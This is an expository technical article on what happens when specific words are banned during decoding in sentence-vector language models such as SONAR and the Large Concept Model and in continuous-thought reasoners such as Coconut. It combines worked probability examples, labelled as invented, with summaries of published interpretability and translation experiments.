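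Errors like these make it harder to judge the effect of a ban. In one of the paper's sample stories, Lily baked a cake and, when it was done, "took it out of the house", where "house" should presumably have been "oven". If "oven" had been on a list of banned words, a reader would probably have blamed the ban. Anyone who tests bans on these models needs to see what the decoder writes from the same vector without the ban.

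### What a ban changes in the probability of a sentence

We can work out from the design of these models how banning a word at the decoder differs from getting the whole system to avoid it. The derivation below uses invented numbers and is not an experimental finding.

Let c be the earlier sentences, v a possible vector for the next sentence and s a possible sentence. The model chooses a vector, and the decoder writes a sentence from it. The total probability of a sentence is the sum over every vector that could have led to it:

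P(s | c) = Σ P(v | c) × P(s | v)

P(v | c) is the probability that the model produces the vector, and P(s | v) is the probability that the decoder turns the vector into that sentence. The earlier sentences don't appear in P(s | v) because the decoder doesn't receive them. Vectors are continuous, so the sum is strictly an integral, but the reasoning is the same. Barrault and colleagues note that their models "cannot produce the probability explicitly", so a researcher can draw vectors from the model but can't look up how likely each one was, and would have to estimate P(v | c) from many draws.

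A ban at the decoder replaces P(s | v) with a version in which every sentence containing the word has a probability of zero. It leaves P(v | c) alone:

P(s | c, with ban) = Σ P(v | c) × P(s | v, with ban)

Conditioning the whole system on avoiding the word means keeping only the cases in which the word would not have appeared anyway. This changes the vectors' probabilities too, by Bayes' rule:

P(v | c, word avoided) = P(v | c) × P(word avoided | v) / P(word avoided | c)

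A vector that rarely leads to a sentence without the word loses most of its probability, and the other vectors gain it.

Suppose a model is continuing a news story in which a committee has just met to consider a plan for a bridge. The model has two possible vectors for the next sentence. Vector A, with a probability of 0.7, represents the committee rejecting the plan. Vector B, with a probability of 0.3, represents the committee postponing its decision. A developer bans the word "rejected". Without the ban, the decoder would use that word 95% of the time when decoding vector A and never when decoding vector B.

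With a ban at the decoder, the model still produces vector A 70% of the time. With full conditioning, the calculation is:

A: 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035

B: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

P(A | word avoided) = 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.3) ≈ 10.4%

So the ban leaves the chance of the rejection at 70%, and full conditioning lowers it to about 10%. The next table adds some possible sentences, assuming that the decoder samples at random and, without a ban, would write "turned down" from vector A 3% of the time and "discussed" 2% of the time.

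| Sentence | Vector | No ban | Ban at decoder | Full conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The committee rejected the plan." | A | 66.5% | 0% | 0% |
| "The committee turned down the plan." | A | 2.1% | 42% | 6.3% |
| "The committee discussed the plan." | A | 1.4% | 28% | 4.2% |
| "The committee postponed its decision." | B | 30% | 30% | 89.6% |

The ban makes a paraphrase of the rejection the most likely output, while full conditioning makes a postponement by far the most likely. But 28% of the time, the ban produces the sentence with "discussed", which doesn't report a rejection even though it comes from the vector for one.

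An editor who dislikes the word "rejected" wants the same news in other words, and a ban at the decoder comes closer to providing that than full conditioning does. A player who bans "spider" from a text game because spiders frighten them probably wants a story without spiders. A decoder ban leaves the spider's vector as likely as before, so the story may still describe a spider as a large, hairy creature with eight legs. Full conditioning would make other scenes more likely, and a program could do this by drawing a new vector whenever the word appeared.

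The gap between the two methods depends on how much the vectors differ in their chance of producing the word. If the decoder avoided "rejected" half the time when decoding vector A, full conditioning would lower A's probability only to 54%. If the decoder avoided the word equally often with A and B, both methods would leave A at 70%. The gap is widest when the decoder can't express A without the word, as may happen with a name. Full conditioning would then never choose A, but the ban would still send A to the decoder 70% of the time, and the decoder would have to write text to which it had assigned zero probability before the ban.

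These figures also hold without random sampling in the decoder. With SONAR's default beam search, each vector decodes into only one sentence, so A must represent a group of similar vectors, 5% of which decode into a sentence without the word. The ban still leaves the group's probability at 70%, while full conditioning still lowers it to about 10%.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale within the sentence, because a ban doesn't change the tokens that come before the banned word. Suppose that without a ban, the decoder turns vector A into a sentence that starts with "The committee" 80% of the time and "Members" 20% of the time. It avoids "rejected" in 1% of the sentences that start with "The committee" and 21% of those that start with "Members", which is 5% overall. With sampling, the ban leaves "The committee" at 80%, although only 16% of the sentences that would have avoided the word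 anyway start that way. The decoder therefore often starts a sentence that is hard to finish without the word. Beam search reduces this problem if one of its five candidates has a different opening.

The example also shows why experiments on bans need to hold the vector fixed. Two independent runs without a ban would produce different vectors 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), with a rejection in one story and a postponement in the other. A researcher who compared one run with a ban to one run without could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the ban.

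SONAR-LLM, as its paper describes it, and the regression version of the Large Concept Model each predict only one vector for a given context. The sum then has a single term, so full conditioning cannot shift to another vector. If the earlier sentences leave open whether the committee rejected the plan or postponed its decision, that one vector has to cover both possibilities. The decoder then selects one as it writes, and a ban on "rejected" can make it more likely to select the postponement.

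## Is the meaning settled before the first word is written?

In models that reason in continuous thoughts, the meaning is mostly settled before the first word. Coconut and similar models usually have their final answer before they write anything, and on some logic problems they have it before the first thought. The steps that lead to the answer can remain undecided for longer, so a ban can change them if the model writes them out. Sentence vectors vary more in how settled their meaning is, because some training methods reward a vector that lies between several meanings.

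### Parallel alternatives in Coconut's thoughts

To examine Coconut's thoughts on ProsQA, Hao and colleagues ended latent mode after one or two of them and recorded the probability that each category name would come first in the model's next written step. A name such as "lempus" takes several tokens, so they multiplied the probabilities of its tokens. If the first token of a two-token name had a probability of 50% and the second had a probability of 66% given the first, the whole name would have a probability of 33%.

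In one example, the puzzle places Alex in the categories lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one thought, "lempus" had the highest probability, at 0.33. After two thoughts, the model had moved on to the categories one step further away, and "rorpus" had a probability of 0.87. Rorpus follows from grimpus, not lempus, so the model had not simply continued from the category it had first rated most probable.

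Hao and colleagues infer that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once. They compare this to breadth-first search, which explores all the branches of a tree one level at a time. A model that writes out its reasoning has to pick one branch and continue from there. Across the test set, the probability was spread over several candidates after the first thought and was more concentrated after the second. Hao and colleagues suggest that the model can judge a category more accurately near the end of a path, because fewer possibilities remain.

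### A ban after the first thought

Suppose a developer makes Coconut start writing after one thought and bans "lempus". The ban removes 0.33 of the probability, so every alternative becomes about 1.5 times as likely. Hao and colleagues didn't test this, but their probabilities suggest that the model would probably start its step with one of the other three categories. None of these is a synonym for "lempus", and a statement about grimpuses means something different from one about lempuses, even if the puzzle contains both.

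The different claim might be an improvement. When Coconut had to start writing after one thought in this example, its reasoning ended at a category the question didn't ask about. With two thoughts, it solved the problem, apparently by reasoning through "grimpus". If "grimpus" was the next most likely name after the first thought, a ban on "lempus" could have started the model on the correct line of reasoning.

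Banning "rorpus" after the second thought would remove 0.87 of the probability and make every other option 7.7 times as likely. The model's next step was nearly settled by then, but the ban would still change the claim because no other word means "rorpus".

The model's output also depends on how the tokenizer splits these invented names. All the category names in the ProsQA problems that Hao and colleagues print end in "pus". If the names share a final token, banning that token would block every category and leave the model unable to write a valid step. First tokens overlap less often. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) report in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* that 17% of the categories they used as training targets share their first token with another category in the same question, so banning that token would block at least two categories.

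Banning only the complete sequence avoids this problem, but, as with "decoding", the model could start the name, be unable to finish it, and write a non-word instead of moving to another branch.

### When the answer becomes fixed

Coconut normally writes nothing until it has finished all six thoughts, so for most bans the question is whether the answer can still change at that point. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) stopped the thoughts early and compared each answer with the one the model gave after all six. They tested written reasoning the same way, by removing whole steps. The table shows how much of its reasoning each model needed, on average, before the answer stopped changing.

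| Model and task | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On ProsQA, Coconut gave practically the same answers with no thoughts as with six. On arithmetic, it needed about four of its six thoughts to reach its final answer with GPT-2, and between one and two with Llama. An early answer can still be wrong, since the Llama version of Coconut solved only 35.7% of the arithmetic problems. The test also treats the answer after the sixth thought as final, so it can't detect whether that answer is still unsettled.

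In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) read token probabilities from each thought to see which of the puzzle's categories had the highest probability. In a GPT-2 model with Coconut training, the final answer dominated from the start. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the next correct step dominated at first, and the final answer dominated only at the end. They conclude that Coconut finds the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it from thought to thought.

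This may still be compatible with parallel search, because the two groups measured different things. Hao and colleagues measured which step the model would write next, while Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured which category the thought itself resembled. A thought can already contain the answer while several first steps remain likely.

Zou and colleagues believe the thoughts stay uncommitted. In their tests of Coconut on GPT-2, the most likely token had a probability below 0.6 on ProsQA and between 0.2 and 0.5 on GSM8k. They interpret this as the model keeping several paths open. However, they appear to have measured probability across the whole vocabulary, whereas Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared only the categories in the puzzle. A thought that gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of unrelated tokens would look undecided by the first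 measure but decided by the second.

In arithmetic, the thoughts often contain the same intermediate results that a person would write down. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten highest-scoring tokens for each thought, along with the numbers in the question, for a complete correct solution with its steps in a workable order. Depending on the model, they found a solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that the model answered correctly. When they searched for solutions to unrelated problems instead, they found one at most 8% of the time.

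One of their examples also shows what a ban would do. Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, so solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus takes her 30 + 40 = 70 minutes. The highest-scoring token was "30" at one thought, "40" at a later one and "70" just before the closing marker. When the model then wrote its answer, "70" scored highest, "90" second and "110" third. With "70" banned, a model that always picks the highest-scoring token would write "90", which is wrong, even though its thoughts had settled on the right answer.

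A ban could sometimes correct a wrong answer. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models answered incorrectly, the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens about half the time. Banning the wrong number would produce the correct one only if it ranked next.

Yes-or-no questions give the clearest sign that an answer is still open. Li and colleagues tested Coconut and CODI on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions such as whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. They ran each question several times with random sampling and kept only those that produced both answers. Then they measured how much support the less likely answer had at each thought.

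Li and colleagues got different results depending on how they measured the model's answer. One answer dominated from early on when they scored "Yes" and "No" as the model's next output, but both kept substantial support until the last thought when they used a separate probe to read the answer from the hidden state. They describe this as a gap between an early bias in the output and a late commitment inside the model. The probe result is the weaker evidence, because a probe that reads the hidden state poorly will also give both answers middling scores.

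The way Li and colleagues selected the questions may be more informative. Coconut's thoughts are not randomly sampled, so unless the researchers added randomness to them, every run of a question had the same thoughts, and the answers differed only because the program sampled different tokens afterwards. For these questions, the thoughts had made one answer more likely without ruling out the other, and a ban on "Yes" would produce a "No".

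### Whether the thoughts determine the answer

If Coconut can solve ProsQA without its thoughts, something other than the thoughts must determine the answer. Hao and colleagues' own results already suggested this. They trained a variant that replaces each thought with the same special pause token, so the model gets extra computation but can't feed its last hidden state back in. The variant scored 96.6% on ProsQA, against 97.0% for Coconut, and 100.0% on ProntoQA, against 99.8%. It did clearly worse only on arithmetic, with 24.1% against 34.1%.

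*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* repeated the ProsQA probing on a model with pause tokens. As in Coconut, the categories that led to the right answer became more probable from one step to the next. This pattern therefore isn't good evidence that feeding hidden states back produces a parallel search, since it also appears in a model that doesn't feed them back. The same paper removed the thoughts from trained models:

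| Model (GPT-2) | ProsQA | ProsQA without thoughts | Arithmetic | Arithmetic without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

The drop in arithmetic suggests that the thoughts matter there, but it may exaggerate how much, because these models had never learned to answer arithmetic problems without thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a single GPT-2 model to answer in three ways: immediately, after written reasoning or after continuous thoughts. On arithmetic, it scored 22.4% when it answered immediately and 22.1% with continuous thoughts, so the thoughts gave no advantage. But training on all three at once may have hurt its reasoning with continuous thoughts, because the same model scored 33.1% when trained only as Coconut.

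Jin and colleagues tested whether Coconut follows the logic of a puzzle. They changed one statement in each of 405 ProsQA puzzles so that the other candidate became the right answer. Among the puzzles it had originally solved, Coconut switched to the new answer only 16.6% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model that wrote out its reasoning. Coconut responded to the changes much better earlier in training, when it still wrote out most of its steps. As thoughts replaced more of those steps, it responded less to the changes, even though its accuracy on the original puzzles rose. It may have learned a shortcut that works on typical puzzles without tracing the path from one category to the next.

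Jin and colleagues also replaced all the thoughts with random noise. This changed none of the fully trained model's answers on ProsQA but 87% of its answers to open-ended arithmetic problems. When they trained a model on the same arithmetic problems with two answers to choose from, noise changed only 10% of its answers. The thoughts seem to matter most when the model has to produce an answer rather than choose one given in the question.

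Most of these experiments used small models, but *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) applied Coconut's training to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues cite it among the studies in which disturbing the thoughts left most answers unchanged.

The one clear exception is a set of small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of only 40 tokens. These models' thoughts favoured the correct next step but also gave substantial probability to its alternatives, as Hao and colleagues had proposed. Removing the thoughts reduced a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that ordinary language training teaches a model to commit to a single token, which makes it harder to keep several possibilities open later.

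Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the variants without continuous thoughts do well on logic problems, and suggest that computing capacity may not be the limiting factor there. The August 2026 version of their paper keeps the parallel-search interpretation. It cites theoretical work showing that a continuous thought can encode several paths at once, but it doesn't respond to the critiques above.

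The model has the answer before it writes the first word, whether the answer comes from the continuous thoughts or from the first pass over the question. The critiques therefore weaken the case for parallel search, but they support the premise that the meaning is settled early, at least for short answers to logic and arithmetic problems.

### Averaged sentence vectors

Training a model to predict sentence vectors by regression favors leaving the meaning open when a text can continue in several ways. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is then the average of the possible vectors, weighted by their probabilities.

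In the earlier example, the committee rejects the plan 70% of the time and postpones its decision 30% of the time. Let a be the vector for the rejection, b the vector for the postponement and d the distance between them. The expected squared error depends on what the model predicts:

Always a: 0.3 × d² = 0.3d²

The average, 0.7a + 0.3b: 0.7 × (0.3d)² + 0.3 × (0.7d)² = 0.21d²

A random draw, a 70% of the time and b 30%: 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × d² = 0.42d²

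Regression therefore favours the average, which may not correspond to any sentence a person would write. Diffusion draws one of the two at random. Its expected error is twice as large, but each draw represents a real sentence.

Barrault and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their regression model produced vectors closer to the true ones than the diffusion models did, but its sentences were much less coherent (see the scores given earlier). They also scored lower on mutual information, which measures how much the preceding text helps to predict the generated sentence.

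When a vector averages two meanings, the meaning may not be settled until the decoder picks a word. The next table gives invented probabilities for the word after "The committee", first for a vector that clearly represents the rejection and then for an average of the rejection and the postponement.

| Next word | Clear vector | Clear vector with ban | Averaged vector | Averaged vector with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
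| "rejected" | 95% | 0% | 55% | 0% |
| "turned" (down) | 3% | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| "discussed" | 2% | 40% | 8% | 18% |
| "postponed" | 0% | 0% | 35% | 78% |

Without a ban, the decoder would most likely write "rejected" from either vector, so a reader couldn't tell which vector produced the word. With "rejected" banned, the decoder would most likely paraphrase it when given the clear vector and describe a different event when given the averaged one.

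Real averages may not decode this neatly. The decoder was trained on the vectors of actual sentences, so a point halfway between two of them could produce a vague or broken sentence that reports neither event. The low coherence score is consistent with either outcome, because broken sentences would also lower it.

Diffusion avoids most of this problem, because the model chooses between the rejection and the postponement before the decoder starts. SONAR-LLM still has it, because its loss depends on the decoder's word probabilities. If the preceding text doesn't show which event comes next, the best vector is one from which the decoder writes the rejection 70% of the time and the postponement 30% of the time. Its expected loss is about 0.61. A vector that made the decoder 99% certain of the rejection would have an expected loss of about 1.39, because it would be badly wrong whenever the committee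 postponed. SONAR-LLM's training therefore directly rewards leaving the choice to the decoder, which regression does only as a side effect.

A researcher could test whether a particular vector has settled the meaning by decoding it many times with random sampling and no ban. If every sentence describes a rejection, however it is worded, the vector has settled the meaning, but if some describe a postponement, which of the two events gets reported still depends on the decoding.

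## Does the sentence vector already contain the wording?

A SONAR vector contains much of a sentence's wording as well as its meaning. But SONAR's decoder was trained mainly on translation, so it often replaces common words with synonyms even without a ban. The choice of common words is therefore still largely open when decoding begins. The choice of names and numbers is less open, and in models that use each vector to store a few exact tokens, the wording is already fixed.

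### How training affects what the vector keeps

The SONAR encoder computes a vector for each token and averages them into a single sentence vector. The decoder receives only this average from the encoder, so any wording it reproduces must come from the average or from what the decoder learned in training about how people usually write.

Training on translation can lead the encoder to drop wording. The encoder turns a sentence in one language into a vector, and the decoder uses that vector to write the sentence in another language. "The committee rejected the plan" and "The committee turned down the plan" can have the same French translation, so the decoder doesn't need information about which English verb the writer used. But training doesn't force the encoder to discard the difference, because a deep decoder can learn to write the same translation from two quite different vectors.

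The agreement objective adds that pressure by penalising the squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation. If the vectors of both English sentences move towards the same French vector, they also move towards each other. Used alone, this objective would give every sentence the same vector, since all the distances would then be zero. Training on translation as well prevents this, because the decoder cannot translate different sentences correctly from the same vector.

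Reconstruction has the opposite effect, because the decoder has to reproduce the original sentence in its original language. "Rejected" counts as an error if the source had "turned down", so the vector has to record which was used. SONAR uses a denoising version, which corrupts the sentence before encoding it and has the decoder restore the original. This makes plain copying harder to learn.

The total loss is

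L = L(translation) + 0.1 × L(agreement) + 0.01 × L(denoising)

SONAR's developers kept the last weight small because larger ones made it harder to match sentences across languages. They compared several combinations of weights and scored translation and reconstruction with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. The last column shows how often a search for a sentence's English translation picked the wrong sentence when the candidates included near copies that differed in, for example, a name or number. All figures are averages over 200 languages.

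| Training | Reconstruction | Translation into English | Wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 33.2 | 19.6% |
| Translation and plain reconstruction | 94.6 | 17.6 | 65.7% |
| Translation and denoising (weight 0.1) | 41.6 | 31.6 | 26.2% |
| Translation and agreement | 27.2 | 31.7 | 14.3% |
| All three (SONAR) | 32.4 | 32.9 | 15.2% |
| SONAR with a fine-tuned decoder | 41.7 | 32.7 | 15.2% |

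The score of 94.6 shows that a single vector can hold almost the exact wording of a sentence, so SONAR's lower score comes from its training objective, not from a limit on what a vector can hold. Training only for reconstruction made the vectors much worse at matching meaning across languages. Barrault and colleagues' Large Concept Model relies on that matching.

The last two rows use identical vectors because the developers froze the encoder while fine-tuning the decoder. They trained the decoder to write a sentence's translation from random points between the vectors of the sentence and its translation. Reconstruction rose by 9.3 points. The vectors must already have contained wording that the first decoder didn't use, unless the new decoder became better at guessing it. How much of the wording is left open therefore depends on the decoder as well as the vector.

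### Paraphrases without a ban

A low reconstruction score can mean that the decoder paraphrased the sentence or got it wrong, because BLEU penalises both. In one example from *SONAR*, the decoder's changes to a long English sentence quoting a professor of medicine are mostly paraphrases. The decoder reproduces the professor's name, university and professional association exactly, but it changes "cautioned" to "warned", "early days" to "early stages", and "chair" to "chairman", which adds a gender that the original left out.

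A ban on "warned" might do no harm here, because the vector came from a sentence with "cautioned" and the decoder may well write that instead. A ban on the professor's surname would be harder to satisfy.

The average over 200 languages also hides large differences between them. SONAR's developers trained further encoders that turn recorded speech into the same kind of vector, then used the fine-tuned decoder to produce transcripts from those vectors. The BLEU scores were 69.7 for English, 64.1 for French, 35.0 for Russian and 25.7 for Swahili. Errors in encoding the speech lower these scores, so the decoder probably reproduces written English at least as closely as the 69.7 suggests. The SONAR paper notes that the model often paraphrases speech instead of transcribing it.

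### Informal tests of the released model

In a few informal experiments, testers encoded about 300 English sentences and their Spanish translations with the released SONAR model. Decoding the English vectors back into English seemed to reproduce the original text word for word every time. Decoding into the other language preserved the meaning very well but did not always produce the expected words.

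The vectors also contained a trace of the source language. A sentence and its translation were always closer together than two unrelated sentences, but the step from the English vector to the Spanish one had almost the same direction and length for every pair. Adding the average step to an English vector made it almost identical to the Spanish one and didn't change the decoded text. This trace therefore doesn't seem to restrict the decoder's choice of words.

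The testers also encoded meaningless sequences, such as "dog" followed by a row of filler symbols, and moved "dog" one place along at a time. The decoder reproduced "dog" in the correct position, but started to make mistakes on sequences of more than about 30 tokens. The vectors for successive positions traced an arc, with smaller steps at later positions. By comparing such vectors, the testers could change a word at one position without changing the same word elsewhere.

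This is stronger evidence that the vectors contain wording than the 300 exact reconstructions are. A language model wrote the test sentences, probably in typical words, so a decoder that knew only the meaning of "A king is a male monarch" would probably write the same sentence. But the decoder could not infer from typical wording that "dog" belongs in fourth place among meaningless symbols, so that information must come from the vector.

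A better test for ordinary sentences would be to encode "The committee rejected the plan" and "The committee turned down the plan" and decode both. If each sentence came back unchanged, the vectors would have to encode the difference in wording. If both came back with "rejected", the decoder would be choosing the more usual verb.

The testers warned that their sample was small, with short sentences in only two languages, and that they hadn't had time to prove their findings rigorously. The reconstruction scores support that caution. An average of 41.7 is far from word-for-word reconstruction, and even the English speech score of 69.7 allows many changes. The most likely explanation is that short, ordinary English sentences come back unchanged and longer ones don't.

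Another informal test supports the same conclusion. Four one-line definitions came back exactly, but in a longer passage "jam" became "encode", "magnitude" became "amount" and "degrades" became "declines". Most of these changes replaced a more colourful or technical word with a plainer one. There was also an error in meaning, even without a ban, when a sentence about encoding text in French and decoding it in English came back with the two languages swapped.

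### What a stronger decoder can recover

*Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor called OmniSONAR and changed how sentence vectors are aligned across languages. Training still pulls the vectors of a sentence and its translation together, but it now also pushes the vectors of other sentences away. Some of these sentences are near copies that a language model wrote to be confusing. For "It was carrying a special mission unit", they include "It was not carrying a special mission unit" and a version with "12 special mission units".

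This training makes the vector sensitive to small wording changes that alter meaning, such as an added "not", but includes no comparable incentive to separate synonyms. Across 200 languages, the rate of wrong matches fell from 15.3% with SONAR to 6.1% with OmniSONAR. That should help with word bans, because a decoder can choose a safe substitute only if the vector distinguishes a rejection from an approval.

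OmniSONAR's vectors keep nearly all the wording. Janeiro and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct whole English documents from their sentence vectors. It scored 99.71 BLEU on 100 documents averaging 6,725 characters. The model had the vectors for the whole document, so neighbouring sentences could have helped it guess some words. But a score this high would be very hard to reach by guessing, so most of the wording must have been in the vectors.

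Even if another model can recover the original wording from a vector, OmniSONAR's ordinary decoder may not strongly favor that wording, because it was trained to translate rather than to reconstruct text exactly. Given the same vector, a decoder trained to translate could spread its probability over several wordings, while one trained to copy could put almost all of it on the original. A word ban changes the decoder's probabilities, so its effect depends more on how that decoder was trained than on what another model could recover from the vector.

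### Vectors that stand for exact tokens

In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) designed vectors that store wording and little else. Their system, CALM, usually packs four tokens into one vector to generate text faster, since it makes one prediction where an ordinary language model makes four.

A separate encoder and decoder convert between tokens and vectors. In the first version, a vector of 10 numbers was enough to recover more than 99.9% of tokens. If errors are independent, the decoder would reproduce a 20-token sentence exactly about 98% of the time. But a slight error in the predicted vector could make the decoder write four unrelated tokens, so a language model couldn't use these vectors in practice.

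Shao and colleagues fixed this by enlarging the vector to 128 numbers and damaging both the vector and the input during training. They added random noise to the vector, dropped 15% of its numbers and hid 15% of the input tokens, which the decoder had to infer from the others. Accuracy stayed above 99.9% even with substantial noise in the vector. They acknowledge that their training still focuses more on reconstruction than on placing similar meanings close together.

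CALM's decoder also leaves less room to rephrase than SONAR's. SONAR's decoder generates tokens from left to right, so after "turned" it can continue with "down". CALM's decoder expands the vector into four hidden states and chooses the token at each position separately.

Suppose one vector stands for the four tokens "committee rejected the plan" and a developer bans "rejected". The decoder has to put another token in the second position and keep the other three. "Turned down" doesn't fit, because it needs two positions. "Refused" would fit, but so would "approved", because training with hidden tokens teaches the decoder which words suit the surrounding text, and both words do.

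In CALM, the meaning is settled before decoding only because the words are. Whether a substitute forced by a ban kept that meaning would be partly luck. The substitute would also affect what comes next, because CALM uses the four written tokens as input when it predicts the next vector.

### Exact numbers

SONAR-LLM's number test shows that a vector can also specify its sentence too loosely. Accuracy rose from 21.6% to 41% when the decoder trained along with the rest of the model, which still left 59% of the answers wrong. A number can get lost when the encoder turns its sentence into a vector, when the model predicts the answer's vector, or when the decoder writes the answer. Since training the decoder nearly doubled accuracy, much of the problem was probably in turning vectors into text. *SONAR-LLM* reaches a similar conclusion and recommends adapting the decoder for tasks such as mathematics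 and code. The result doesn't completely isolate the decoder, because the model that predicts the vectors trained alongside it and could adapt to it.

This kind of looseness doesn't help a ban produce a paraphrase. If a vector leaves the decoder unsure whether to write "4817" or "4871", banning the right number will probably make it write the wrong one.

### When a ban works against the vector

The more closely a decoder follows the wording in its vector, the less it has learned about choosing among the words that remain after a ban. Banning a word with a probability of 60% makes each alternative 2.5 times as likely. If the banned word had a probability of 99.9%, each alternative becomes 1,000 times as likely, so the output depends on differences between the alternatives that had almost no effect before the ban.

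The next table compares two decoders that both prefer "rejected" after "The committee". The probabilities are invented.

| Next word | Loose decoder | Loose decoder with ban | Literal decoder | Literal decoder with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rejected" | 60% | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| "turned" (down) | 25% | 62.5% | 0.03% | 30% |
| "refused" | 10% | 25% | 0.02% | 20% |
| "discussed" | 4% | 10% | 0.01% | 10% |
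| "approved" | 1% | 2.5% | 0.04% | 40% |

With the ban, the loose decoder writes a paraphrase 87.5% of the time. The literal decoder does so only half the time, and its most likely word is the opposite of the original. Without the ban, the literal decoder would have looked more reliable.

The training objectives make such a difference plausible. In reconstruction, the loss for this word is −log p("rejected"). It stays the same whether the remaining 0.1% of the probability goes to "refused" or to "approved", so this example does not train the decoder to prefer the synonym. In translation, the training data contain many sentences about rejections in which human translators sometimes chose "rejected" and sometimes "turned down". A decoder that gives both verbs substantial probability will have a lower loss across these examples.

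A literal decoder wouldn't necessarily rank "approved" first. Networks tend to give similar scores to words that occur in similar contexts, so synonyms of "approved" tend to score close to it. Opposites such as "rejected" do too, because sentences about a committee approving a plan are much like sentences about one rejecting it.

For common verbs, SONAR's decoder is probably closer to the loose decoder, because it was trained mainly on translation and it paraphrases even when the task doesn't require it. For names, it may be closer to the literal decoder, since a name usually stays the same in translation and the training data rarely includes an alternative.

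### Predicted vectors may be looser

All the reconstruction tests above start from the vector of a real sentence. The Large Concept Model and SONAR-LLM decode vectors they have predicted, which may specify the wording less precisely.

The averaging that regression encourages can blur the wording of a sentence without blurring its meaning, as in an average of "rejected the plan" and "turned down the plan". SONAR's fine-tuned decoder should decode such an average well, because it was trained on points between the vectors of sentences with the same meaning.

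SONAR-LLM's training puts even less pressure on its vectors to specify the wording, because it rewards vectors that leave such choices to the decoder. Diffusion models are trained to produce vectors like those of real sentences, so if the training succeeds, their vectors should contain about as much information about wording as real ones do.

Small prediction errors probably don't matter much to SONAR's decoder. In a brief informal test, decoding started to break down when the added noise was about half as long as the vector, though this threshold varied a lot with the text. Noise of that size lowers the cosine similarity with the original vector to about 0.89. Smaller errors may change the wording without destroying the sentence.

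*SONAR-LLM* doesn't measure how much its predicted vectors determine the wording. Its tests score the text's quality and its overlap with a reference, which doesn't show how many other wordings the same vector would have allowed. A researcher could test this by decoding both predicted vectors and the vectors of real sentences, and comparing how much probability the decoder gives its first choice for each word. If that probability were lower for predicted vectors, and the difference went to synonyms, word bans on these models would produce more paraphrases than the reconstruction tests suggest.

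## What does a decoder write when its preferred words are forbidden?

A decoder usually writes a synonym when a ban covers one or two common words. If the ban covers a name, a number, a technical term, or many words at once, the decoder often writes another form of the banned word, a related word with a different meaning, or a broken sentence.

Most of the evidence comes from machine translation. Nobody appears to have published a test of a word ban on SONAR or on a Large Concept Model, and the main studies of continuous thoughts don't include one. Such a test wouldn't be hard to set up. SONAR's decoder runs on the software library fairseq2, and Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues added a word ban to that library for their 2023 paper, *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*. According to a copy of SONAR's manual on Socket, a website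 about software packages, SONAR passes any extra settings to the library's text generator, so a developer could probably switch on a ban without changing the decoder.

### How close translation comes

In translation, too, the source sentence determines what to say, and the decoder chooses the words. *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024) explains that SONAR's text encoder and decoder both started from the parameters of NLLB, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages.

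The main difference is that a translation decoder can look back at every word of the source sentence each time it picks a token, while SONAR's decoder has only one vector for the whole sentence. If a ban removes the Czech word for "detention", a translation decoder can use the English word to find another translation. SONAR's decoder has to recover the word's exact meaning from 1,024 numbers that also encode the rest of the sentence. One vector can store most of a sentence's wording, so that meaning may well be there, but the decoder may not use it as well. The translation results therefore probably make a ban on SONAR's decoder look somewhat safer than it is, especially for names and numbers. A Large Concept Model adds a further risk because it decodes predicted vectors rather than vectors encoded from real sentences.

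### Pressing harder on the banned words

Jon and colleagues compared three ways of keeping words out of English-to-Czech translations. A score penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of a banned word. Beam filtering drops a candidate sentence when it completes a banned word. A milder version drops the candidate only if the decoder gave that word a probability below a threshold. The third method appends the list of banned words to the English sentence and trains the model to avoid them. The first two methods act only on the decoder's output, but in the third the list passes through the encoder and can change everything the model computes.

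In the paraphrasing test, the model translated 50 English sentences. Jon and colleagues then banned all the content words of each translation and had the model translate the sentence again. They measured quality with BLEU and COMET. BLEU measures the word sequences that a translation shares with reference translations, and they used up to 1,000 references per sentence so that many synonyms would count as correct. COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, compares the output with the source as well as a reference, so a good synonym can score well even if no reference contains it. Higher COMET scores are better, but they aren't percentages.

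The table gives the results for penalties that apply only when the decoder completes a whole banned word.

| Penalty | Banned words still produced | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 46.5 | 0.599 |
| 0.2 | 89% | 46.6 | 0.612 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 46.0 | 0.599 |
| 1 | 62% | 42.6 | 0.594 |
| 2 | 46% | 35.5 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 30% | 26.8 | 0.387 |

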